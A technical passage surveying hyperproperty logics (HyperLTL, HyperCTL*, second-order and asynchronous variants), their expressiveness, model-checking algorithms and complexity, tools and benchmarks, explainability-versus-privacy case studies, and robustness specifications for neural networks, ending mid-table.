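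In *Temporal Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner proves that no CTL* formula can express observational determinism. Suppose that one does, and that it has ten subformulas. The proof uses a series of machines without inputs, each with a single run, where machine n outputs a signal only at step n. Each machine satisfies observational determinism because it has only one run. Ten subformulas can be true or false in at most 1,024 combinations, so two of the first 1,025 machines must have the same combination at step 1. A new machine starts in a shared initial state and then behaves like either of these two. Its two branches agree on every subformula, so the formula accepts it too. But the new machine has two runs with different outputs, so it violates observational determinism. The same argument works for any finite number of subformulas.

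HyperCTL* combines the names of HyperLTL with the freely placed quantifiers of CTL*:

```
φ ::= a_π | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ | ∃π. φ
```

Every temporal operator must still be in the scope of a quantifier, and ∀π. φ abbreviates ¬∃π. ¬φ. The main change is that ∃π. φ holds at step i if φ holds for some run π that matches the most recently named run up to and including step i. The shutdown requirement becomes ∀π. G ∃π′. F off_π′. HyperLTL is the part of HyperCTL* in which all quantifiers are at the front.

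These semantics require more than a set of recorded runs. They use a Kripke structure, a graph whose nodes are the system's states, with arrows for the possible steps and a label on each state listing the propositions true there. A quantifier ranges over paths through the graph, and two states with the same label may have different outgoing arrows.

Clarkson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that makes two nondeterministic choices, the outer one first:

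```
(l := 0  or  l := 0)  or  (l := 1  or  l := 1)
```

An observer who sees l at the end can infer the outer choice but not the inner one. The formula for the hidden inner choice is

```
∀π. X ∀π′. X (l_π ↔ l_π′)
```

The first X moves π past the outer choice. The variable π′ then ranges over all runs with the same outer choice, and l must be the same in both runs one step later, after the inner choice. The formula does not require the outer choice to be visible. The choice is visible in this program, and we could require that separately with ∃π. ∃π′. X X ¬(l_π ↔ l_π′).

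No HyperLTL formula is equivalent to this one. To see why, compare the program with another:

```
(l := 0  or  l := 1)  or  (l := 0  or  l := 1)
```

Here the final value reveals only the inner choice, so the HyperCTL* formula is false. But if a run records only the value of l, both programs have the same two runs, one ending in 0 and one in 1. Whether a HyperLTL formula holds depends only on the set of runs, so it cannot be true of one program and false of the other. HyperLTL can be sufficient if runs record more. If a proposition b recorded the outer choice, we could write ∀π. ∀π′. X (b_π ↔ b_π′) → X X (l_π ↔ l_π′).

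HyperCTL* is also useful for secrets that arise during a run, such as a key that a server generates when a user logs in. A quantifier placed at the moment of login can compare continuations that share the same past and differ only in the new key.

### Lockstep and a fixed number of names

In both logics, X advances all the named runs by one step, and the other temporal operators also advance the runs together. A formula therefore compares step 5 of one run with step 5 of another. Suppose one run outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, … and another outputs 0, 0, 1, 1, …. An observer without a clock sees the same change from 0 to 1 in both, but G (o_π ↔ o_π′) is false because the outputs differ at the second step. A formula can allow for a fixed delay, as in G (o_π ↔ X o_π′), but not for a delay that varies freely between runs.

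Comparing runs in lockstep is appropriate for hardware with a common clock, and it can expose leaks through timing. For example, a program might count a secret number down to zero and then stop. If the observer can see when it stops, runs with secrets 3 and 8 differ at the step where the shorter one finishes, so the program violates observational determinism. Finkbeiner notes that this comparison is often too strict for concurrent software. It is also too strict for many agents, because one extra retry shifts every later tool call by a step.

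A formula also has a fixed number of names. With two names, ∀ covers every pair of runs but compares only two runs at a time, so comparing more requires more names. Clarkson and colleagues give a formula that limits a deterministic program to leaking at most n bits, assuming that all secrets are equally likely. It requires that among any 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same public inputs, at least two have the same public outputs. This takes three names for a limit of one bit and 1,025 for ten bits. Some requirements relate all the runs of a system at once. One example is that all runs finish by a common deadline, which HyperLTL cannot express with any number of names.

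## What HyperLTL cannot express, and the logics that extend it

A HyperLTL formula compares a fixed number of runs in lockstep, with all the runs chosen before the first step, and is either true or false. Other logics drop one or more of these restrictions, which often makes the checking problem undecidable.

### A step that all runs share

The common deadline is beyond HyperLTL only in one sense. If a finished run stays finished, two names are enough:

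```
∃π. ∀π′. F done_π ∧ G (done_π → done_π′)
```

If every run finishes by step 100, one of them finishes last, possibly tied with others, and the formula holds when π is that run.

This does not work for a condition that can become false again. Suppose a server is ready for an update only at some steps, and an administrator wants to schedule the update for a step at which the server is ready in every run. Comparing runs in pairs is not enough, because if the server is ready at steps 1 and 2 in one run, 2 and 3 in another, and 1 and 3 in a third, every two runs share a ready step but all three do not. Naming more runs in the formula does not help, since a larger example of the same kind defeats it. Finkbeiner credits Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat with the 2015 proof that no HyperLTL formula expresses such a requirement. A HyperLTL formula quantifies over runs first, so the step can depend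 on the runs, whereas the administrator has to choose the step first.

First-order logic with an equal-level predicate, written FO[<,E], allows this. Its variables stand for points, where a point is one step of one run. The formula x < y means that x comes before y in the same run, and E(x, y) means that x and y have the same step number, possibly in different runs. The administrator's requirement becomes

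```
∃x. ∀y. E(x, y) → ready(y)
```

HyperQPTL instead keeps the named runs of HyperLTL and adds quantifiers over propositions. A quantified proposition q is a sequence of true and false values that all runs share, like marks on a common calendar:

```
∃q. ∀π. F q ∧ G (q → ready_π)
```

HyperQPTL can also mark every other step and so require that a proposition have the same value in all runs at each even step. FO[<,E] cannot express this requirement.

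### What an observer knows

An agent knows a fact at a given step if the fact is true at that step in every run that has looked the same to the agent so far. In KLTL, the temporal logic of knowledge, K_a φ means that agent a knows φ. The definition assumes that the agent remembers every past observation and can count steps. A secret bit s stays hidden from the agent if G (¬K_a s ∧ ¬K_a ¬s) holds in every run.

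HyperLTL can express what an agent knows from watching a whole run, but it cannot always express that the agent knows something at some unspecified moment. For example, all runs look alike to an observer who sees only a clock, so "at some step this observer knows that the server is ready" means that there is a step at which the server is ready in every run. This is the same as the administrator's requirement. Conversely, KLTL cannot express some HyperLTL formulas, because it cannot compare two runs at an unlimited number of steps. HyperQPTL covers both logics, and *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) shows that FO[<,E] already does.

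Common knowledge is harder to express. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Distributed systems use common knowledge to make several machines act at the same moment.

This example is adapted from *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2023). Every run has one or more steps labelled a, then at most one b, then any number of c's, and finally d forever. Agent 1 cannot tell b from c, and agent 2 cannot tell a from b. In the run aaad…, both agents know that the second label is a. Agent 2 cannot tell this run from aabd…. If the run were aabd…, agent 1 could not tell it from aacd…, and if it were aacd…, agent 2 could not tell it from abcd…, where the second label is b. So agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows the second label, and the label is not common knowledge.

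A run with more a's at the start needs a longer chain, so no fixed number of names is enough. Beutner and colleagues therefore introduced second-order HyperLTL, written Hyper²LTL, which can also quantify over sets of runs. In simplified syntax, φ is common knowledge in the run π if

```
∃X. π ∈ X
    ∧ (∀π′ ∈ X. ∀π″. (π′ ~₁ π″ ∨ π′ ~₂ π″) → π″ ∈ X)
    ∧ (∀π′ ∈ X. φ(π′))
```

where π′ ~₁ π″ means that agent 1 cannot tell the two runs apart. The set X contains π and every run that a chain of such confusions can reach, and φ must hold in all of them. In the example, any such X contains abcd…, so the formula is false.

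Model checking for Hyper²LTL is undecidable, and *The Complexity of Second-order HyperLTL* (Frenkel, Regaud and Zimmermann, 2023) showed that it is much harder than the halting problem. Common knowledge needs only the smallest suitable X, which is built by starting with π and repeatedly adding the runs that an agent could confuse with those already in the set. Beutner and colleagues approximate such sets from below and above, which settles some cases. But Frenkel and colleagues proved that the problem remains undecidable even if formulas use only sets built this way.

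### Runs that proceed at different speeds

Lockstep comparison can reject a program whose runs differ only in timing. *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) gives a short program that branches on a secret. Both branches change the public output in the same way, but one first writes to a temporary variable, so its output changes one step later. The sequence of outputs is the same, so the program satisfies observational determinism as Zdancewic and Myers defined it, but it violates the HyperLTL formula.

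Asynchronous HyperLTL can slow runs down before comparing them. A stuttering of a run repeats some of its steps, each finitely often. Writing β ▷ π for "β is a stuttering of π", observational determinism becomes

```
∀π₁. ∀π₂. ∃β₁ ▷ π₁. ∃β₂ ▷ π₂. (l_β₁ ↔ l_β₂) → G (o_β₁ ↔ o_β₂)
```

In the example program, you can align the two runs by repeating one step of the run whose output changes earlier. The same method handles an agent's extra retry, provided the retry changes nothing the observer can see.

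*Asynchronous Extensions of HyperLTL*, by Bozzelli, Peron and Sánchez, defines two logics. Stuttering HyperLTL skips steps instead of repeating them. Its temporal operators can jump in each run to the next step at which one of a chosen set of LTL formulas changes truth value. Context HyperLTL can advance some of the named runs while the others wait. Model checking is undecidable for both, as it is for asynchronous HyperLTL, but both have decidable fragments that contain all of HyperLTL.

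Because the asynchronous formula ignores pace, it also ignores timing leaks. The countdown program satisfies the formula even though its stopping time reveals its secret. The formula is therefore suitable only if the observer has no clock.

### Degrees of satisfaction

Many useful systems violate strict security requirements slightly, and a plain "no" does not tell a slight violation from a gross one. Graepler, Monmege and Talbot, in *Reasoning About Quality in Hyperproperties*, give each formula a value between 0 and 1. The value of ¬φ is one minus the value of φ, "or" takes the larger of two values, and ∀ and G take the lowest value over all runs or steps. Formulas can also include other functions, such as weighted averages. Let agree(π, π′) be the share of public propositions on which two runs agree at the current step. Then

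```
∀π. ∀π′. samelow(π, π′) → G agree(π, π′)
```

gives the worst agreement ever reached between two runs that start with the same public data. If there are four public bits and such runs never differ in more than one at a time, the value is at least 0.75. This does not measure how much leaks, since the one bit that differs may be the whole secret.

When propositions are either true or false, such a formula has only finitely many possible values. Graepler and colleagues use this to translate any threshold question, such as whether the value is at least 0.75, into ordinary HyperLTL, although the translation can be exponentially longer. These formulas are therefore easier to write but no more expressive than HyperLTL.

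The other version gives less weight to later steps, and it does go beyond HyperLTL. Suppose step i has weight 1/(i + 1), counting from 0. Two runs that first differ at step 1 then score 0.5, and two that first differ at step 9 score 0.9. The rationale is that an attacker is less likely to wait a long time for a leak. An algorithm can compare the value with a threshold to within any chosen margin of error, but exact methods exist only for some classes of formulas.

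### Where model checking stops being decidable

Finkbeiner's survey arranges the main lockstep logics in two chains, in which each logic is strictly more expressive than the one before it. One chain contains logics that describe sets of runs, and the other contains logics, such as HyperCTL*, that describe the tree of possible continuations.

| Chain | Logic | What its formulas quantify over | Model checking of finite systems |
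|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of runs | HyperLTL | runs, all chosen at the start | decidable |
| | FO[<,E] | points | decidable |
| | HyperQPTL | runs, and marks that all runs share | decidable |
| | S1S[E] | points, and any sets of points | undecidable |
| Trees | HyperCTL* | runs, chosen at any step | decidable |
| | MPL[E] | points, and sets of points that form one whole path | decidable |
| | HyperQCTL* | runs, and marks on the nodes of the tree | undecidable |

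The logic MSO[E] is exactly as expressive as HyperQCTL*. In both chains, model checking becomes undecidable once a formula can mark different runs differently. In HyperQPTL, a mark on step 5 applies to step 5 of every run, but in S1S[E] a set can contain step 5 of one run and not of another. This lets S1S[E] describe a terminating computation of a Turing machine, so a model checker for it would solve the halting problem. Model checking is also undecidable for Hyper²LTL, which contains HyperQPTL.

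### Knowing why a decision was made

Finkbeiner and Siber use these logics to define when a system is explainable. They treat explainability as an intended flow of information, whereas security requirements forbid unintended flows. In their example, an applicant repeatedly applies for a job in accounting, sales or IT, and each application records a gender. At the same time, a recruiter decides which job and gender to look for, and the applicant gets an offer if both match. In the explainable version, the applicant sees the recruiter's choice afterwards, while in the unexplainable version they see only whether there was an offer.

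Suppose a woman applies for IT when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. In the explainable version she knows that applying for sales would have brought an offer. In the unexplainable version she cannot rule out that the recruiter wanted an accountant, so she knows that some other application would have succeeded but not which one. Finkbeiner and Siber write the requirement as

```
G (¬offer → ⋁_{α,β} K_a ((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))
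```

where α and β range over the applicant's attributes and ⋁ means that at least one pair must work. The arrow ◇→ is a counterfactual, meaning roughly that in the runs most similar to the actual one in which the applicant has attributes α and β, there might have been an offer. Because ⋁ comes before K_a, the same pair has to work in every run that looks the same to the applicant.

The requirement is a hyperproperty because K_a compares runs that look alike, and the counterfactual compares each of them with runs in which the applicant acted differently. Finkbeiner and Siber translate the whole logic into FO[<,E], which makes its model checking decidable.

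The definition of "similar" can exclude changes that an applicant cannot make. If it excludes a change of gender, a woman rejected because the recruiter wanted a man has no valid explanation. The system then violates the requirement even if the recruiter's choices are public.

*An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) studies the conflict between explainability and privacy. In a Dutch auction, the price falls step by step and the first bidder wins. Suppose bidder 2 bids at the second step and bidder 1 at the third. Bidder 1 lost by not bidding at the first or second step (a bid at the second would have tied, with a chance of winning). But if bidder 1 cannot see other bids, bidder 1 cannot rule out that bidder 2 bid at the first step, in which case only a bid at the first step could have helped. Bidder 1 therefore does not know the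 cause of the loss.

No finite list covers all such causes, because an auction can last any number of steps. The requirement therefore quantifies over sets of action sequences:

```
G (lost → ∃X. K_a (X causes lost))
```

Quantifying over sets usually makes model checking undecidable, but here the quantified set X can appear only as the cause of an outcome. Under the definition used here, an outcome has at most one cause at each step of each run, so the algorithm only has to check that the cause is the same in all runs that look alike.

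The privacy requirement is G ¬K₁ b₂, meaning that bidder 1 never knows that bidder 2 is bidding. Finkbeiner and colleagues checked both requirements on auctions with two to five bidders. One version of the auction announces when the first bid arrives but not who made it.

| What bidder 1 sees of the other bids | Bidder 1 knows why it lost | Bidder 2's bids stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | yes |
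| Every bid | yes | no |
| When the first bid arrives, with 3 to 5 bidders | yes | yes |
| When the first bid arrives, with 2 bidders | yes | no |

Explainability requires the user to be able to tell apart runs with different causes, while privacy requires some runs with different secrets to look the same. The announcement can satisfy both because the cause depends on when the first bid came, and the secret is who made it. With two bidders, a bidder who hears the announcement without having bid knows that the other one did. Even with three, the privacy requirement only prevents bidder 1 from being certain who bid first. Bidder 1 can still narrow it down to two people.

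These definitions also assume an ideal user who knows every run the system could produce and draws every conclusion that follows. A real applicant could have all the necessary information and still not work out the reason. The method also needs a finite model of the system, and the models in the experiments had at most a few thousand states. So the method does not apply directly to a large neural network that screens job applications.

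The auction logic can express explainability and some privacy requirements, but it is not a general language for either. Finkbeiner's survey concludes that privacy, explainability and fairness arguably all fit Clarkson and Schneider's definition of a hyperproperty, but that a specification language with a unifying theory for all three "remains out of reach for now".

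## How hyperproperties are model checked, and what it costs

A model checker decides whether a finite model of a system satisfies a formula. For HyperLTL, one algorithm can do this for every formula and every Kripke structure, given enough time and memory. The time and memory it needs depend mainly on the number of quantifier alternations, which are switches between ∀ and ∃ at the front of the formula. Observational determinism (∀∀) has no alternation, while noninference (∀∃) and generalized noninterference (∀∀∃) have one each.

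### Removing the quantifiers

The algorithm uses Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite graph that reads an infinite sequence of labels. It accepts the sequence if some matching path through the graph visits a marked state infinitely often. Standard tools translate any LTL formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying it. For HyperLTL, the automaton reads several runs side by side, so each label is a tuple with one entry per named run. Finkbeiner describes the procedure, which has five steps:

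1. Negate the formula, so that it describes an error.
2. Translate the part after the quantifiers into an automaton over tuples.
3. Take the innermost quantifier. If it is ∃π, combine the automaton with the system, so that the entry for π has to follow a real run, and then delete that entry from the labels. This deletion is a projection. The new automaton accepts the remaining runs if some run of the system could fill the gap.
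4. If the quantifier is ∀π, rewrite "for all runs" as "there is no run for which it fails". In automata, this means taking the complement (an automaton that accepts exactly what the old one rejects), removing π as in step 3, and taking the complement again.
5. Repeat until no names are left. If the final automaton has no accepting path, there is no error and the system satisfies the original formula.

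The one-bit system that outputs its secret, {(0,0), (1,1)}, shows how this works. Without public inputs, noninference is ∀π. ∃π′. G (¬h_π′ ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′)), and its negation is ∃π. ¬∃π′. G (¬h_π′ ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′)). The automaton for the G subformula accepts a pair of runs if π′ always has secret 0 and the outputs always agree. In this system, π′ can only be (0,0), so projecting out π′ gives an automaton that accepts π if its output is always 0. The complement accepts π if its output is ever 1. Intersecting the complement with the system leaves the run (1,1), so the system violates noninference and (1,1) is the counterexample.

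If the system also has the run (0,1), π′ can output either bit. After projection, the automaton accepts every π with a constant output, and its complement accepts only runs whose output changes. The system has no such run, so noninference holds.

The exponential growth comes from complementing the automaton. Combining an automaton with the system only multiplies their sizes, so a system with 10 states and an automaton with 3 give at most 30. But after a projection, the automaton guesses the deleted run and accepts if any guess works. The complement may accept only if every guess fails, so it has to track all the guesses at once. Each of its states records which of the 30 states the guesses could have reached, and there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, such sets. (Infinite runs need some extra bookkeeping.) If the formula has another alternation, combining this automaton with the system again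 makes it ten times larger, and the next complement may have 2 to the power of ten billion states.

### Cost in the size of the system

Finkbeiner's survey gives the complexity of model checking as the system grows and the formula stays the same:

| Quantifier alternations | Trees | Acyclic graphs | General graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L | NL | NL |
| One | L | NP or coNP | PSPACE |
| k | L | level k of the polynomial hierarchy | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE |

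L and NL are the least demanding classes in the table. Algorithms in both have only enough memory for a fixed number of pointers into the graph, but those in NL can also guess. An NL algorithm can refute observational determinism, for example, by guessing two runs step by step, remembering only the current state of each, until their outputs differ. A system with 1,000 states has a million pairs of states, and a pair of pointers takes only 20 bits. An ordinary program can't guess, but it can search all million pairs, as a model checker does after self-composition. With three runs there are a billion combinations, so even in these classes the search becomes very large as the formula quantifies over more runs.

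PSPACE allows memory that grows polynomially with the size of the system, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in this class. Two alternations raise the complexity to EXPSPACE, where memory may grow exponentially, and each further alternation adds another exponential. From two alternations on, the hardest cases provably need more than polynomial memory, because of the theorem that computers can solve more problems with more memory.

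Systems without loops are much easier to check. In a tree, every run ends in its own leaf, where the last state repeats forever, so there are at most as many runs as states. An algorithm can try every combination of runs, whatever the order of the quantifiers. In an acyclic graph, branches can merge again, which allows many more runs. For example, 30 two-way choices in a row need about 90 states but give about a billion runs. With loops, the number of runs can be infinite.

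Model checking long formulas takes a lot of computation even for small systems. For HyperLTL the problem is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the running time for all formulas. *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* Is Even Harder* (Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues, 2025) notes that HyperCTL\* model checking is non-elementary even when the system is fixed and only the formula varies.

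In practice the growth can be milder. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) present AutoHyper, the first complete tool for HyperLTL with any number of quantifier alternations. They tested it on random formulas with one to four alternations and found that later complements took hardly more computation than earlier ones, and sometimes less. Random formulas may be easier than the ones people write, but the result suggests that the automata usually stay far below their maximum size.

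### Checking requirements before there is a system

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any set of runs satisfies a formula. Solving it can reveal that a security requirement contradicts a system's intended function before anyone builds the system. It also shows whether one requirement implies another, because A implies B exactly when no set of runs satisfies A and violates B.

For example, generalized noninterference does not imply noninference, because a system whose only run has secret 1 and output 0 satisfies generalized noninterference but has no run with the dummy secret 0. The implication holds if we also require some run to have secret 0 throughout, because generalized noninterference then guarantees a run that combines that secret with the low behaviour of any other run.

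Satisfiability is harder than model checking because there is no given system to limit which runs to consider. It is PSPACE-complete for formulas without quantifier alternation and EXPSPACE-complete for formulas in which all ∃ quantifiers come before all ∀ quantifiers. Checking whether one ∀-only formula implies another falls into the second case, because negating the implied formula turns its ∀ quantifiers into ∃. Satisfiability is undecidable if an ∃ can follow a ∀, as in noninference.

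Fortin and colleagues showed that HyperLTL satisfiability is Σ¹₁-complete, which makes it harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether a finite, finished computation exists, and a search through all candidates will find one if it does. HyperLTL satisfiability instead amounts to deciding whether a certain kind of infinite object exists. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether tiles from a finite set can cover an infinite grid so that neighbouring tiles match and one chosen tile appears infinitely often in the bottom row. Let each run describe one row of tiles. A formula can require that some run contain the chosen tile infinitely often and that every run have another run that fits above it. This formula is satisfiable exactly when such a tiling exists. Because HyperLTL satisfiability is Σ¹₁-complete, no program can confirm every satisfiable formula, or every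 unsatisfiable one, even with unlimited time. Satisfiability is harder still for HyperCTL*, because some of its formulas can be satisfied only by systems with uncountably many paths.

Satisfiability can still be checked in useful special cases. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic*, translate HyperLTL into first-order logic, which has mature automatic provers. In the translation, P(x, i) means that a proposition is true in run x at time i, and further statements track the state of an automaton for the part of the formula after the quantifiers. If that part is a safety property, as in both noninference and generalized noninterference, the translation needs no arithmetic, only a function that gives the next time step. Their tool, FOLHyper, was the first that could prove formulas unsatisfiable for any order of quantifiers, so it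 can establish implications that involve generalized noninterference, though it may run forever without giving an answer.

### Asynchronous and second-order logics

For logics that let runs proceed at different speeds, model checking can be harder than satisfiability. In *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL*, Regaud and Zimmermann (2026) studied a version in which formulas quantify over trajectories, which are schedules that determine which of the named runs advance at each moment. They proved that model checking is as hard as deciding whether statements of second-order arithmetic, which can quantify over numbers and sets of numbers, are true. If the formula asks only for some suitable trajectory to exist, satisfiability is no harder than for HyperLTL, because every satisfiable formula is satisfied by some countable set of runs and the check can ignore larger sets. Model checking must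 consider all the runs of the given system, and a system that can output either 0 or 1 at every step already has uncountably many.

Model checking second-order HyperLTL, which can quantify over sets of runs and so express common knowledge, becomes decidable on systems without loops. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde (2026), in *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures*, showed that the problem is in PSPACE for trees and in EXPSPACE for acyclic graphs. If formulas use only sets that a fixed rule builds up by adding runs, it takes polynomial time on trees and exponential time on acyclic graphs. A tree with 50 runs has 2⁵⁰ sets of runs, and a general formula may range over all of them, but a rule that only adds runs must stop after at most 50 additions. These results matter mostly for recorded executions, which are finite and which monitoring tools often store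 as trees.

### Faster methods and what they give up

Self-composition is the most scalable method, but it works directly only for formulas without quantifier alternation. The tool MCHyper makes one copy of a circuit for each named run, adds a small circuit that detects violations, and passes the result to an ordinary hardware model checker. MCHyper can handle circuits with thousands of latches, each of which stores one bit. Such a circuit has far too many states to list, so the model checker represents large sets of states by formulas. To use MCHyper on a formula with an alternation, the user has to either replace the formula by hand with a stronger one that has only ∀, or specify how to choose the runs that ∃ requires.

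Another method treats a ∀∃ formula as a game. One player builds π step by step, and the other answers each step with a step of π′. If the second player has a winning strategy, the formula holds. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system, but the method can miss true formulas because the second player must move without knowing the later steps of π. Suppose each run outputs two bits, one after the other, and each bit can be 0 or 1. The formula requires that for every π there is a π′ whose first bit equals the second bit of π. This holds because all four combinations of bits occur. But the second player must choose the first bit of π′ before the opponent chooses the second bit of π, so it has no winning strategy.

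Prophecy variables solve this problem by making the opponent announce something about the future of π, in this case its second bit. The other player can copy the announcement and wins if it turns out to be false. The method can verify every true formula if it is given suitable prophecies. In 2023, automatic methods could find these only for very small systems and for formulas whose part after the quantifiers is a safety property.

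Beutner and Finkbeiner used AutoHyper to measure how often games fail without prophecies. In a set of random problems, the formula was true in 61.1% of cases and the game method proved it in 60.4%. That is a good result, but random problems probably make the method look better than it is, because many benchmarks from the literature have no winning strategy. The lack of a winning strategy also doesn't show that a formula is false.

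Bounded model checking examines only the first steps of each run, up to a chosen depth. To prove that a formula holds, it assumes that everything after that depth counts against the formula, and to prove a violation, it assumes that everything after counts in the formula's favor. For properties of single runs, the problem becomes whether some assignment of bits satisfies a Boolean formula. For hyperproperties, the Boolean formula itself contains "for all" and "there is" over bits, so checking it requires a solver for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), a much harder problem. The method is good at finding violations that appear early. But a G that must hold forever covers steps past any depth, so the original version could never prove generalized noninterference for a system that keeps running. Later versions can settle some formulas of this kind by also looking for loops in the runs.

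AutoHyper is still guaranteed to give an answer, but it often avoids building the complement that is hardest to compute. For ∀π. ∃π′. ψ, it first removes π′, leaving an automaton that accepts every π for which a suitable π′ exists. The formula holds if this automaton accepts every run of the system. Existing programs for such inclusion checks can often decide this after exploring only part of the complement. This approach does not improve the worst case, and it works only for the outermost alternation.

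### Timings

Beutner and Finkbeiner checked generalized noninterference on small programs that have secret and public inputs and all satisfy the property. They varied the number of bits per variable and ran four inclusion checkers on a Mac Mini with a limit of 60 seconds. The table gives the times in seconds for three of the programs, with a dash where the checker ran out of time.

| Program | Bits | States | Spot | RABIT | BAIT | FORKLIFT |
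|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 17 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| A | 3 | 65 | 0.56 | 0.86 | – | 22.73 |
| A | 4 | 129 | 0.99 | 5.51 | – | – |
| B | 1 | 11 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| B | 2 | 27 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 35.7 | 5.43 |
| B | 4 | 291 | 1.46 | – | – | – |
| C | 1 | 21 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 3.15 | 1.00 |
| C | 3 | 225 | – | 45.2 | – | – |

For each program, the last row shows the largest width that any of the four checkers could finish. The running times are a poor predictor of this limit. Spot took 1.46 seconds on program B with 291 states but failed on program C with 225. The models are much smaller than the circuits MCHyper can handle, which shows how much harder a single quantifier alternation makes model checking.

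On other problems, AutoHyper was roughly as fast as HyperQube, a bounded model checker. AutoHyper took 96 seconds to find a known bug in a concurrent data structure with 4,941 states, compared with 618 for HyperQube. For a protocol that gives five processes turns at a shared resource, HyperQube found a violation within ten steps and took 17 seconds, while AutoHyper took 282. HyperQube had an advantage in these comparisons, because Beutner and Finkbeiner set in advance how deep it searched and whether it looked for a proof or a violation. AutoHyper's results also showed that HyperQube had given wrong answers on two problems in its own published benchmarks, including one where a protocol that was supposed to be unfair turned out to be fair.

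*OmegaHyper* presents a reworked version of AutoHyper that is up to orders of magnitude faster on 120 published benchmarks. AutoHyper makes a separate state for every combination of values of the variables that never change, such as a secret PIN, and those that are free at every step, such as the choice of the next thread. Among other changes, OmegaHyper instead attaches conditions on these variables to the transitions, which reduces one program with a three-bit PIN from 9,342 states to 731. Bounded tools still do better when a short counterexample exists.

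### Checking a design

Most of these tools expect circuits or low-level state machines. Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, connect them to Alloy, a language for describing software designs. Their example is a system for reviewing conference papers, in which one reviewer should learn nothing about papers assigned only to others. The low inputs are the assignments and reviews of this reviewer's own papers, and the low outputs are the editor's decisions on them. The result depends on how the editor decides:

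| The editor's decision on a paper | Noninterference | Generalized noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| The most favourable of its reviews | holds | holds |
| Any one of its reviews, chosen freely | fails | holds |
| Any one of the reviews of all papers, chosen freely | not reported | fails |

If an editor chooses freely among a paper's own reviews, the same reviews may lead to different decisions. This violates noninterference even though no secret influences the decision. If the editor can choose among the reviews of all papers, a decision may reveal that a reviewer gave another paper the same verdict. The tool checked these cases for up to three reviewers and three papers. A design that passes could still fail with a fourth reviewer or paper, although many design mistakes already show up in small examples.

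### Software with unbounded data

Ordinary programs use numbers and data structures of unlimited size, so a finite graph cannot represent them exactly. One alternative is to write a proof in a program logic. In Hoare logic, the classic example, {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the program C runs, Q is true when it finishes. Relational versions compare two runs, and in Hyper Hoare Logic, P and Q can describe sets of states with any combination of ∀ and ∃.

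In *Hyper Separation Logic*, Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier (2026) extend this to programs that use the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs. They prove, for example, that a program made of several function calls satisfies generalized noninterference. The proof relies on a frame rule, which allows us to verify a function using only the memory it touches and then add facts about the rest. These facts can describe all states, such as "in every state, location h exists", but they can't assert that a state exists, because the function might never finish and so have no final state. Gospodinov and colleagues checked the logic in the proof assistant Isabelle. The method is more general but less automated, because the user still has to supply the proof for each program.

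A proof that a program has no memory errors does not show that it meets information-flow requirements. Never crashing with a memory error is a trace property, because a single run that crashes this way would refute it. A program can have this property and still print a secret key.

Finding a violation is often more useful than a proof, but for a ∀∃ formula it is also difficult, because it requires a run π and a proof that no run π′ matches it. *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (Correnson, Nießen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a voting program that should add one to A's count after a vote for A and one to B's count after a vote for B. By mistake, a vote for B sets B's count to A's count plus one. The program is required to be symmetric, meaning that for every run there is another with the two counts swapped at every step.

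After one vote, the counts are (1,0) or (0,1), which is consistent with symmetry. Two votes for A give (1,0) and then (2,0), so a symmetric program must also have a run that gives (0,1) and then (0,2). But after (0,1), another vote for A gives (1,1), and another vote for B leaves the counts at (0,1). No run matches, so we can conclude that the program is not symmetric without specifying the correct counts.

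Four runs are easy to check by hand, but a program that reads arbitrary integers has infinitely many. Correnson and colleagues therefore use symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of concrete inputs and collects the conditions under which each path is possible. One engine searches for a run π, and another encodes the condition that no inputs produce a matching run π′. Users choose where to compare the runs, for example at each output, so the runs can take different numbers of steps between comparisons.

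This method can show violations that testing cannot, because it can prove from the code that a required run does not exist. The prototype found violations in its test programs within seconds and without human help. It handles only relations that must hold at every comparison point. Because it examines runs only up to a limited length, finding no violation does not prove that a program that runs indefinitely is correct.

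## Robustness, monotonicity and consistency of neural networks

Most requirements on neural networks use only "for all" quantifiers, so they avoid the quantifier alternations that make model checking computationally hard. They rarely need temporal operators either, because a classifier's run has only one step. They are still hard to verify because a network has far too many possible inputs to list, and often thousands of neurons.

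In the table, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs, usually the largest change in any one coordinate, and class(f(x)) is the label with the highest score.

| Requirement | Formula | Runs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at x₀ | ∀x′. ‖x₀ − x′‖ ≤ ε → class(f(x′)) = class(f(x₀)) | 1, once f(x₀) is known |
| Global robustness of labels | ∀x, x′. ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)) | 2 |
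| Global robustness of scores | ∀x, x′. ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ | 2 |
| Lipschitz bound K | ∀x, x′. ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ | 2 |
| Monotonicity in input i | ∀x, x′. xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, all other inputs equal → f(x) ≤ f(x′) | 2 |
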